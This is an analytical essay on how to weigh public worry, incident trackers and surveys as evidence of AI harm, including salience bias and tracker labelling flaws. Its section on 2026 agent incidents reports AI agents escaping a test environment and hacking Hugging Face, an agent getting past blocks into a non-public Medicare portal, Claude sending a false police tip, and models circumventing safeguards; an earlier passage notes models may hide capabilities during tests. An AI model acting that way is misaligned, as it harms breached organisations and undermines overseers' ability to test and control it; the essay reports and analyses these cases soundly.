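Critics can object that no record ever counts against a feared harm. If a year passes without the harm, the person who fears it can say that it is still coming or, if regulators took precautions, that the precautions prevented it. A government that accepts this reasoning could keep restrictions in place forever, and the people living under them could not show that they were unnecessary.

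This objection is sound against fears with no evidence behind them. But an expectation supported by evidence rests on separate claims, each of which can prove false. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol could break into Zero Energy did prove false, and a precaution that depended on it should have lapsed for that model, whatever anyone feared about its successors. Regulators can also set a restriction to expire by a certain date unless new tests or incidents support it, which puts the burden of renewing it on those who expect the harm.

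Official warnings about AI-assisted hacking show how anticipated harm can count before it is documented, and how vague wording makes such warnings less useful. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by 22 September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations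 in several sectors were reporting incidents.

So some of the expected harm did begin to appear in the record. This modestly supports the June warning but hardly supports the November one, since the rise had begun before the NCSC's head spoke. Neither warning gave a number that could have proved too high. The attacks were also of a familiar kind, some way short of an AI model finding its own route into a hardened network. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, only working faster and more cheaply.

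The reply is weakest for loss of control, the risk on which people most want early action. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. A model that stays below a threshold may therefore lack the capability or be hiding it, and someone who fears the worst can cite a pass as evidence of danger as readily as a failure. A pass would count against that fear only if testers had independent grounds for thinking that the model had shown its full capabilities.

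## The view that public worry counts in its own right

People who hold this view argue that public worry often reflects who controls a risk, who agreed to it and who gains from it, none of which appears in a count of harms. They think a regulator loses this information by treating worry as a rough guide to danger and setting it aside once better evidence arrives.

Suppose two people each lose $500 because of AI. One let a trading program manage some of her savings after reading a warning about it. The other had to pay for a hotel because a landlord's screening program wrongly rejected him. The two would be equal in a count of losses, but most people would think the second worse, because he had no say in whether the program was used and the landlord got the benefit of it. If his neighbours worry about such programs more than the losses alone would warrant, they may be responding to this difference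 rather than misjudging the odds.

### What a count of harms leaves out

Much of the evidence for this view comes from psychologists who asked people to rate hazards. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) compares how ordinary people and experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by riskiness. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements mostly followed how many deaths a hazard causes each year. Ordinary people's judgements depended more on what Slovic calls dread, a cluster of ratings that includes whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, whether people can control it, and whether its risks and benefits fall on the same people. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic concluded that ordinary people often lack facts about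 hazards, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns.

We can't tell from ratings like these whether people fear nuclear power because they can't control it or call it uncontrollable because they already fear it.

People also raise control and fairness when they talk about AI. *The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 paper on how people take up generative AI, notes that most Americans want more control over its use in their lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that focus group participants discussing AI and work often talked about respect and being replaceable. A worker who keeps her job but takes orders from a scheduling program may have a complaint that doesn't show up in unemployment figures.

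Public worry can matter to a regulator because it may be a sign that a harm is likely, or because it may show what people object to in a risk, whatever its size. It can also have effects of its own. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) observe in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that risks experts consider minor often arouse strong concern and substantially affect society and the economy.

A single poll result may fit more than one of these reasons. In *Risk Perceptions*, Bostrom describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public ranked chemical waste and water pollution highest, and indoor air pollution much lower. Radon seeps into houses from the ground, whereas a company that dumps chemical waste imposes the risk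 on its neighbours, so the public's ranking may reflect a reasonable view of fairness. It may also reflect how often chemical waste had been in the news.

### How vivid examples distort judgements of risk

Salience bias is the tendency to judge a risk as more likely when examples of it are vivid or recent. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed the usual explanation, which works like this:

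1. Someone has to judge how common a thing is but can't count the cases.
2. They notice how easily examples come to mind, or would if they tried.
3. They take this ease as a measure of frequency. It usually works, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones.
4. Anything else that makes examples easier to remember, such as fame or a recent news story, therefore makes the thing seem more common than it is.

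In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some heard 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard the reverse. Listeners asked to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Incentives may not help much. People also tend to think, wrongly, that more words begin with K than have K as their third letter, and paying for accuracy in one version of an experiment on this made no difference.

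Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for similar errors in judgements about real dangers. They told a group of students in Oregon that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. They also counted the deaths that a local newspaper reported on 184 days. Some of the results were:

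| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 15 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 715 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

Tornadoes killed slightly fewer people than lightning, but the students' estimate for tornadoes was more than five times their estimate for lightning. Across the whole list, the causes with the most coverage tended to get higher estimates than others that killed about as many people.

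The students guessed fewer than half the true number of homicides, so the word "overestimated" needs care here. They mostly overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Their average estimate was 379 deaths for botulism, which killed two people a year, and 25,900 for heart disease, which killed 738,000. This pattern may have little to do with vividness, since people may start from one figure and adjust it too little. The differences between their estimates for about equally common causes are better evidence of salience bias.

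Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 61 other people whether a friend, a relative or anyone else they knew had died of each cause. On average, these reports of personal experience tracked the true figures slightly less well than the students' estimates did. Students know few people old enough for strokes to be common, and a person's experience of AI harm similarly depends on their job and friends.

The estimates still rose fairly steadily with the true figures, which ranged from one death a year to more than a million. In a related experiment, people could generally pick the deadlier of two causes if it killed at least twice as many, though with some glaring exceptions. People may therefore be able to tell very common dangers from very rare ones but be unreliable when comparing two that are similarly common. These findings concern beliefs about frequency, and people may worry most about a danger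 they know to be rare.

### How worry can feed on itself

Salience bias can also spread from person to person. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call this an availability cascade. After a striking event, a few people declare that a danger is serious. Others, who know little about it, reasonably take their word. As more people repeat the claim, everyone has more examples in mind and the claim seems more plausible. Some people privately doubt it but go along to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies or officials who publicise particular cases to set off a cascade. One of their examples is companies that publicise enormous jury awards because they want limits on lawsuits.

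Cascades are a problem for anyone who reads a poll as evidence of danger. If a thousand people worry because of the same news story, their answers amount to one piece of evidence about the danger, and polling another thousand would only measure the worry more precisely.

But a belief that spreads through a cascade may still be true. Kuran and Sunstein's examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights and the campaigns against smoking, and they credit such campaigns with overcoming apathy about neglected problems. A critic who calls concern about AI a cascade still has to show that the concern is mistaken.

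Kuran and Sunstein want to insulate civil servants more from sudden public demands, and they propose a public database of scientific information about risks. They also think that policy should reflect people's "reflective values, including their tolerance for uncertainty". Someone who thinks public worry counts in its own right could accept most of this. It is harder to say who should decide whether an objection to AI is a considered value or a reaction to recent news, since officials insulated enough to ignore a panic can also ignore a fair complaint.

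### Experiments on worry about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms, as critics of the AI industry charge. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

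The catastrophe stories changed participants' ratings by the following amounts, where "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi had corrected for running many tests:

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
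| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the charge of distraction. It narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The paper's title is a little stronger than these mixed results, which show no consistent distraction. A commentary on LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and treats the charge as false. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could raise every rating at once, which a government can't do with its budget.

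The results also show that salience can affect worry. Reading a handful of headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, although nothing about AI had changed. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, at least after one short reading.

None of the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi measured was the participant's own experience of harm. Their likelihood question covered the next ten years, so even an answer about "present" harms was a forecast. Their results therefore do not show that people worry most about what they have experienced.

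In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI to find out what would move them to act, for example by signing a petition. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages at random and asked for the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction came last. These scores are relative, so someone who never picked an extinction message may still be worried about extinction. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, so one low-scoring message can pull down the average, as one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did for mental health.

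Trippenbach and colleagues describe jobs and children as "tangible, lived risks", but they did not test whether respondents had lived through them. A parent may sign a petition about chatbots to protect a child who has not been harmed. US unemployment was about 4% at the time, so most people who chose the messages about jobs probably feared losing work to AI but had not yet lost any.

Their data on internet searches come closer to linking worry with harm. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, each time the press covered a death in which a chatbot had allegedly played a part. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025. The deaths were real, but most people searching knew of them only from the news. To mobilise the public, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". That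 makes them availability entrepreneurs in Kuran and Sunstein's sense, although such campaigns can do good.

### Correcting surveys for salience

Telling people to disregard the news does not seem to work. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned one group of students that publicity and memory would mislead them, and the group did no better than one that wasn't warned. In a second attempt, they also showed students badly wrong earlier answers and asked them to improve on them. About 54% of the warned students' answers were better than the earlier ones, compared with 52% of the other students' answers. Researchers therefore have to change the questions or the analysis.

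Pollsters can ask what worries people before showing them a list of risks, because the list brings examples to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but people rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment when they aren't prompted. Open questions favour topics in that day's news, so a survey needs both an open question and a list, with the open question first.

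When the list does appear, its order should vary between respondents, because early items can influence later answers, much as a starting figure does. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave some students a starting figure of 1,000 deaths from electrocution and others a figure of 50,000 deaths from motor vehicles. The students given the higher figure made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Varying the order stops such effects from always favouring the same risk, though it doesn't remove them from any one person's answers.

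Researchers can compare answers to a question about frequency, such as "Out of 1,000 adults in your state, how many lost money to voice-cloning fraud last year?", with the best available records. They can't do that with "How worried are you about voice-cloning fraud?", which has no wrong answer. People's estimates of frequency will still be biased, as they were for causes of death. Smaller questions may help, such as how many fraudulent calls a typical household gets and how often somebody pays. A separate question should ask whether the respondent has experienced this kind of fraud.

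Researchers can also compare changes in worry with changes in news coverage. Suppose the share of people worried about cloned-voice calls rises from 30% to 45% in three months. If news stories about such calls tripled while losses stayed level, coverage is the likelier cause. If losses rose and coverage did not, people are probably reacting to what has happened to them or to people they know. Coverage and losses will often rise together, because the press reports on fraud. Researchers can then compare regions with similar coverage but different losses, or see whether worry fades when coverage falls but losses continue.

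These corrections make worry a better guide to how common a harm is, but they don't capture objections about control, consent or fairness. A tenant may know that a screening program seldom makes mistakes and still object that he never agreed to it. Anyone who judged worry only by how often harm occurs would count such objections as errors. Pollsters have to ask about them directly, for instance whether people knew that AI was in use, whether they could have refused it and who they think benefits.

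## How much of what incident trackers record has happened

Incident trackers are easier to misread than polls about worry, because an "incident" sounds like something that has happened. On 5 December 2026, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor listed a single total of about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (April 2026) gives the latest published split, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. About 37% of entries were therefore labeled as hazards, meaning the harm had not occurred. If that share still holds, the December total includes about 7,200 hazards. These figures depend on labels assigned by language models, which make mistakes.

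### How the OECD's monitor labels an event

The OECD has used this method since November 2024 and is relabelling older entries to match:

1. A news service groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
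3. The models then classify each article in the event separately, using its text instead of the summary. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the most common one.
4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor and decides whether it belongs with any of them.

In the OECD's example of the third step, the models have already labelled an event with three articles as an incident. They then label two of those articles as hazards, so the event's label changes to hazard.

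Checking the articles should catch errors in the summary, but a majority vote is a poor way to find out whether somebody was hurt. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong doses. A local newspaper reports that a patient was poisoned, while two national ones discuss what the fault could do to patients. The monitor would record a hazard, because two of the three articles describe one, even though a patient was poisoned. It would be better to look for any article with evidence of harm and then check that article, though one bad article could then more easily cause a false record of an incident.

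Some entries don't fit the OECD's definitions. The OECD's entry *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) is about a fault that stopped people uploading files for about four hours. According to the model's explanation of its label, there was "no indication of harm to health, property, rights, or communities", but the outage was still an incident because a malfunction disrupted the service. Under the OECD's definition, disruption counts only if it affects critical infrastructure.

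Other entries are composite narratives, which describe a general pattern, warning or estimate rather than a single event. The OECD's entry *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) summarises a warning from Rubrik, a data security company, that businesses are adopting AI agents faster than they can control them. (AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) *A pragmatic classification framework* found that the monitor's filters let through such narratives, along with accounts of potential vulnerabilities. The OECD's definition of a hazard includes a "circumstance", which may be broad enough to cover Rubrik's warning, but the warning is not evidence that anyone has suffered a breach.

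The monitor can also count one event twice. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitor has two entries for this event, both dated 28 July. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) mentions one other victim, and its *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentions four. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. So stories that run for months, through an inquiry and then a trial, are especially prone to double counting.

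Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's reports up to early September 2026, keeping those in which harm had occurred and AI had contributed, and grouped the records that belonged together. This left 6,129 incidents, roughly a third of the monitor's combined total, which was about 18,935 in OECD figures from 10 November. The other two thirds may still include reports of real harm, because grouping removes duplicates of those too.

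The OECD has analysed the monitor's contents mainly as news coverage. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, intermittent or falling. A theme's share can fall while the harm it covers grows, if other themes grow faster. According to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference presentation, the number of reported incidents is increasing but remains stable as a share of all AI-related events in the news. According to the monitor's current front page, that share has fallen. Neither trend in the share measures the rate of harm, because the denominator is all AI news, which also grows when companies launch products.

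### Three other trackers

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. So does AIAAIC, a repository whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to rate entries from the AI Incident Database. The four trackers differ in how easily a user can remove harm that did not occur:

| Tracker | What it includes besides harm that occurred | Can a user filter this out? |
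|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Hazards | Partly, by label, but some labels are wrong |
| AI Incident Database | Near misses, listed as incidents; other potential harm, listed as issues | Issues yes, near misses only by reading the entries |
| AIAAIC | Events that could cause harm | Safest to check each entry |
| MIT tracker | Near misses, inherited from the AI Incident Database | Mostly, by severity, but slight harms go too |

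The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when the OECD's monitor had 14,530 entries. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. They advise against admitting forecasts, laboratory demonstrations, routine outages and totals that nobody can trace to particular events. Editors following this advice would probably reject both the file upload outage and Rubrik's warning. Editors add a later lawsuit or inquiry to the existing entry, so a long-running story shouldn't produce several entries, although a fraud campaign and one of its episodes may each get one.

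The AI Incident Database's editors record allegations without ruling on them. In a recent entry on its front page, an AI tool that an Australian doctor used to take notes "reportedly" added a false claim that a patient used psychedelic mushrooms. Editors use words like "reportedly" and "allegedly" when a claim is unproven and can drop them once a court or regulator has made a finding. They also use these words for events that a government has confirmed, so a search for titles without them would miss some proven harms.

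Atherton and McGregor define near harm more narrowly than most people would define a near miss. It is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, or if a bank employee stops a payment to a voice-cloning fraudster. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. This rule makes sense for a collection of failures, but the collection will include few cases where built-in safeguards worked, so it is a poor source for estimating how often they are needed.

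An entry's standard fields don't separate harm from near harm, and a single field lists the people "harmed or nearly harmed". Reading the reports may not show whether harm occurred either. CSET's annotators couldn't tell for almost half of their early batch.

AIAAIC has a wider scope because it also includes events that could cause harm, as Sidhu and colleagues note. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms draws on over 2,000 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues count 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They describe screening only the OECD's reports for harm, on the grounds that the other two databases curate incidents directly. Some of those 2,872 may therefore be near misses or potential harms.

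MIT's tracker adds ratings but no new incidents. A language-model system built by the company Arcola AI reads the AI Incident Database's reports and rates each incident on 13 types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm, using five levels of severity from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a large number of "Negligible" ratings for physical injury doesn't mean a large number of slight injuries. A fraud that empties someone's savings account, for example, may be severe for financial loss and negligible for physical injury. If the fraud also causes serious distress, it counts under psychological harm as well, so adding up the 13 categories gives more harms than there are incidents.

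Of the filters in the four trackers, the severity filter comes closest to isolating experienced harm. An incident rated "Negligible" on all 13 types probably did little harm to anyone. But excluding such incidents removes slight harms that did occur along with near misses, and the harms that remain may still be only alleged. MIT reports that the rating system agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. TIME reported that the approach had not yet been fully validated.

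### Sorting the agent incidents of 2026

Several 2026 reports about AI agents show why an event can need more than one label. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks and into non-public areas of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent also wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

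The Medicare breach is documented harm to the government, because an intruder got into its system, read files that were not public and left others behind. Most organisations would consider a break-in harmful even if nothing was taken, though someone who requires a measurable loss might call it a near miss. For patients the harm is only potential, unless investigators find that the agent reached personal records. The government made the breach public in September, so for about three months a tracker that relied on news could not have listed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries among officials.

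The second case comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour by the company's model, Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, but according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam.

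It is well established that Claude submitted the tip, but not that any harm resulted. If a detective had believed it, the tip could have wasted an investigator's time or put an innocent person under suspicion. If someone would have acted on the tip had it not been labelled spam, it was a near miss for those harms. If nobody would have believed it, it is better evidence of a hazard, which is that Claude may send false information to people who could act on it. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". The company has an interest in that judgement, but the spam label on this tip supports it.

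The largest number from that autumn is also the hardest to classify as experienced or anticipated harm. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources and included incidents from both internal tests and the real world, and both failed and successful attempts to get round safeguards. Some of the testing resembled exercises in which companies deliberately try to make their models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

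The total may include some documented harms and near misses, but most of it seems to be evidence of hazards. Incidents not known to have caused harm may still have caused some, especially while investigators are still looking. The total also depends on how much testing companies do. A company that runs ten times as many tests on an equally safe model will record about ten times as many incidents.

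A search that Anthropic reported earlier that month used a much stricter threshold. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search confirmed four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it found no others of similar or greater severity. An earlier search had missed one of the four, so this kind of search can miss incidents. Still, four and tens of thousands could both be accurate counts, because the first covers only break-ins by one company's models and the second covers all kinds of misbehaviour at more than one company.

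Under the AI Incident Database's guide, the Axios total would normally not count as an incident, because nobody can trace most of it to particular events. The OECD's monitor could record those tens of thousands of episodes as a single event, which would count the same as the four-hour outage and half as much as the Hugging Face breach.

### What the records show about children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They excluded duplicates and speculation with no observed event, but included cases in which a child had faced a "credible worst-case risk of harm". Coders flagged cases when they could not confirm from the reports that harm had fully occurred.

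Each incident received at most one code for harm to the individual child:

| Main harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 |
| Psychological | 409 |
| Autonomy | 135 |
| Physical and health | 85 |
| Privacy and information security | 75 |
| Other | 40 |
| Not enough information to assign one | 112 |

Sexualised images and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 475 incidents in the first row and a third of the whole collection. In one case, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. In another incident, coded under autonomy, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Both incidents count as experienced harm.

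The flagged cases are less clear, and they appear in the same counts. Two coders independently assessed 150 incidents and had trouble agreeing on the flags, which cover what a tracker's user most needs to know. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was only 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat the flags as indicative.

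Jiao and colleagues also classified incidents by cause. They attributed 779 mainly to how people and organisations deployed or governed AI, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failures and 59 to the handling of data. Their coders' agreement on these causes was moderate too, so the exact numbers are provisional. But they attributed about four times as many incidents to deployment and governance as to technical failures, which supports their view that testing a model before release won't reveal many of the harms that later reach the news.

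The study identifies three kinds of slow harm that such records probably undercount: growing dependency on an AI system, subtle persuasion, and chronic difficulty in regulating emotions. A child may talk to a companion chatbot every evening for months without any single message breaking a rule or giving a journalist something to report. Some such cases are still recorded, and addiction or compulsive use was the most common type of psychological harm, with 79 incidents. The coders assigned no incidents to desensitisation, another slow harm in their codebook, but because the collection is built from public reports, this is weak evidence that children aren't affected.

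Recording only one main harm for each child hides any others. Jiao and colleagues coded the Almendralejo case under representation and dignity because the harm lay in how the images depicted the girls. Any distress the girls suffered is therefore not counted among the 409 psychological cases. The study also contains no child's own account, since journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms described every incident.

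### What a tracker total can be cited for

The OECD's December total counts news events that language models had classed as AI incidents or hazards. The AI Incident Database's total counts events, as its editors define them, in which someone publicly alleged harm or near harm involving AI. One entry in either may cover thousands of people or nobody, so neither total measures the number of victims. Adding the trackers' totals together would count events more than once, because MIT's tracker uses the AI Incident Database's entries and the others often cover the same events.

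*A pragmatic classification framework* argues that because so many harms go unreported, a tracker probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm even if it overcounts some incidents. This is plausible for common harms such as fraud. The FBI received more AI-related complaints in 2025 alone than the OECD's monitor has entries for all years, although those complaints are mostly allegations too. The argument is much weaker for rare events that attract heavy coverage. Few journalists would overlook an AI agent hacking a well-known company, so a tracker that lists one such breach twice could overstate the total.

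A single entry, once someone has checked its sources, can establish that a kind of harm has happened at least once. Researchers can estimate how many of a tracker's entries describe experienced harm by reading a random sample. If they found documented harm in 120 of 200 OECD entries, they would estimate the share at 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The December total would then include between about 10,500 and 13,100 entries with documented harm, before removing duplicates.

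## What surveys and complaints show about experience and fear

Surveys and complaint files can record harms that never reach an incident tracker, such as a pensioner's payment to a scammer using a cloned voice, when no journalist heard about the case. The person describing the harm is often the one who suffered it, which is rarely true of news reports. But victims often can't tell whether AI played a part, and many survey questions don't clearly separate what people have experienced from what they fear.

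### What Claude users had seen and what they expected

During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. Claude asked the questions, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude then read the transcripts and judged whether people who raised a harm were speaking from first-hand experience or from expectation. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, gives these shares of all interviewees:

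| Harm | Had seen it | Expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 29% | 8% |
| Illusory productivity | 17% | 1% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 5% | 7% |
| Job displacement | 4% | 14% |

Illusory productivity means that the time AI seems to save is spent checking its work or handling a heavier workload. Cognitive atrophy means losing skills, or the habit of thinking for oneself, by relying on AI.

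Most people who raised AI's mistakes had experienced them, while more than three quarters of those who raised job displacement were describing something they expected. Still, about 3,200 people, or 4% of the interviewees, spoke about job displacement from experience. One, an American writer, said a former employer had replaced them with an AI.

However, Anthropic counted first-hand observation of other people as experience, though not news reports, so interviewees could report harms they had seen but not suffered. About 24% of teachers described signs of cognitive atrophy, three times the share among all interviewees, and they were presumably talking about their students. These percentages can't be converted into a number of people harmed, because several teachers may have noticed the same student, or one teacher may have noticed many.

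People can also encounter a fault without being harmed by it. Nearly half the lawyers had encountered AI's unreliability, the largest figure in the table. That figure counts a lawyer who loses a few minutes spotting an invented court case before filing a document, as well as one who files it and may lose the client, so it probably includes many cases in which little or no harm followed.

Anthropic observes that people spoke about AI's benefits mainly from experience and were more speculative about its harms. Of those who mentioned benefits for learning, 91% had realised them in some way, whereas 46% of those worried about cognitive atrophy had seen it. The interview questions may explain part of this difference. Claude asked about past benefits (whether AI had "ever taken a step towards" what the person wanted) but about possible harms (whether AI "could be developed" in ways contrary to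 the person's values). Someone whom AI had already harmed could answer the second question truthfully without mentioning that harm.

The results also depend on how much of each interview Claude analyzed. It found concern about unreliability in 27% of answers to the question about harms, but found discussion of unreliability in 37% of interviews when it analyzed the whole conversation.

Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who had found Claude useful enough to keep using, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. The sample therefore leaves out people who gave up on AI after a bad experience and people who lost work to AI but never used Claude. Anthropic also makes Claude, and used it to ask the questions and classify the answers. If Claude tends to misclassify vivid fears as experiences, it will do so throughout the 80,508 interviews, and a larger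 sample would not fix the error. The split between seen and expected harm is a useful description of what these users talked about, but not an estimate of how many people AI has harmed.

### How wording changes the share who report harm

A survey that represents the whole population avoids the problem of asking only satisfied customers. In late 2024 two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents. They drew their sample from a randomly selected panel, interviewed people without internet access by telephone, and weighted the answers to match the population. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports that 67% of the public had experienced some form of online harm a few times and 39% had experienced it many times. It also reports that 94% were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of harmful AI-generated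 content.

In these figures, two thirds of the British public reported encountering online harms that "may have been" AI-generated. The executive summary omits that qualification when it describes "high exposure to AI-generated harms", although for each type of harm at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had generated what they encountered. The question also covered things people had merely come across, so the two-thirds figure is not the share of people who suffered harm from AI. The 58% who reported financial fraud or scams, for example, must include many who deleted a suspicious message and lost nothing.

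Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute had asked narrower questions a few months earlier. Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Deepfake*, surveyed 1,403 UK adults about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. They asked whether people had personally encountered six types. The two surveys produced very different figures:

| Survey | What people had encountered | Share |
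|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | False information | 61% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Financial fraud or scams | 58% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Deepfake images or videos | 58% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Content promoting violence, abuse or hate | 39% |
| Sippy and colleagues | Deepfakes of entertainers and influencers | 50% |
| Sippy and colleagues | Deepfakes made to entertain or educate | 49% |
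| Sippy and colleagues | Deepfakes of politicians | 34% |
| Sippy and colleagues | Pornographic deepfakes | 19% |
| Sippy and colleagues | Other potentially harmful deepfakes | 16% |
| Sippy and colleagues | Deepfakes of someone they knew, used for fraud | 9% |

For fraud, the share is 58% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey and 9% in Sippy and colleagues' survey. The Institute asked about any scam that might have involved AI, whereas Sippy and colleagues asked about a fraudster who impersonated someone the respondent knew, for example by cloning a relative's voice. The surveys were also five months apart, and Sippy and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. But even within their survey, where the same people answered every question in the same week, the share ranges from 9% to 50% across questions.

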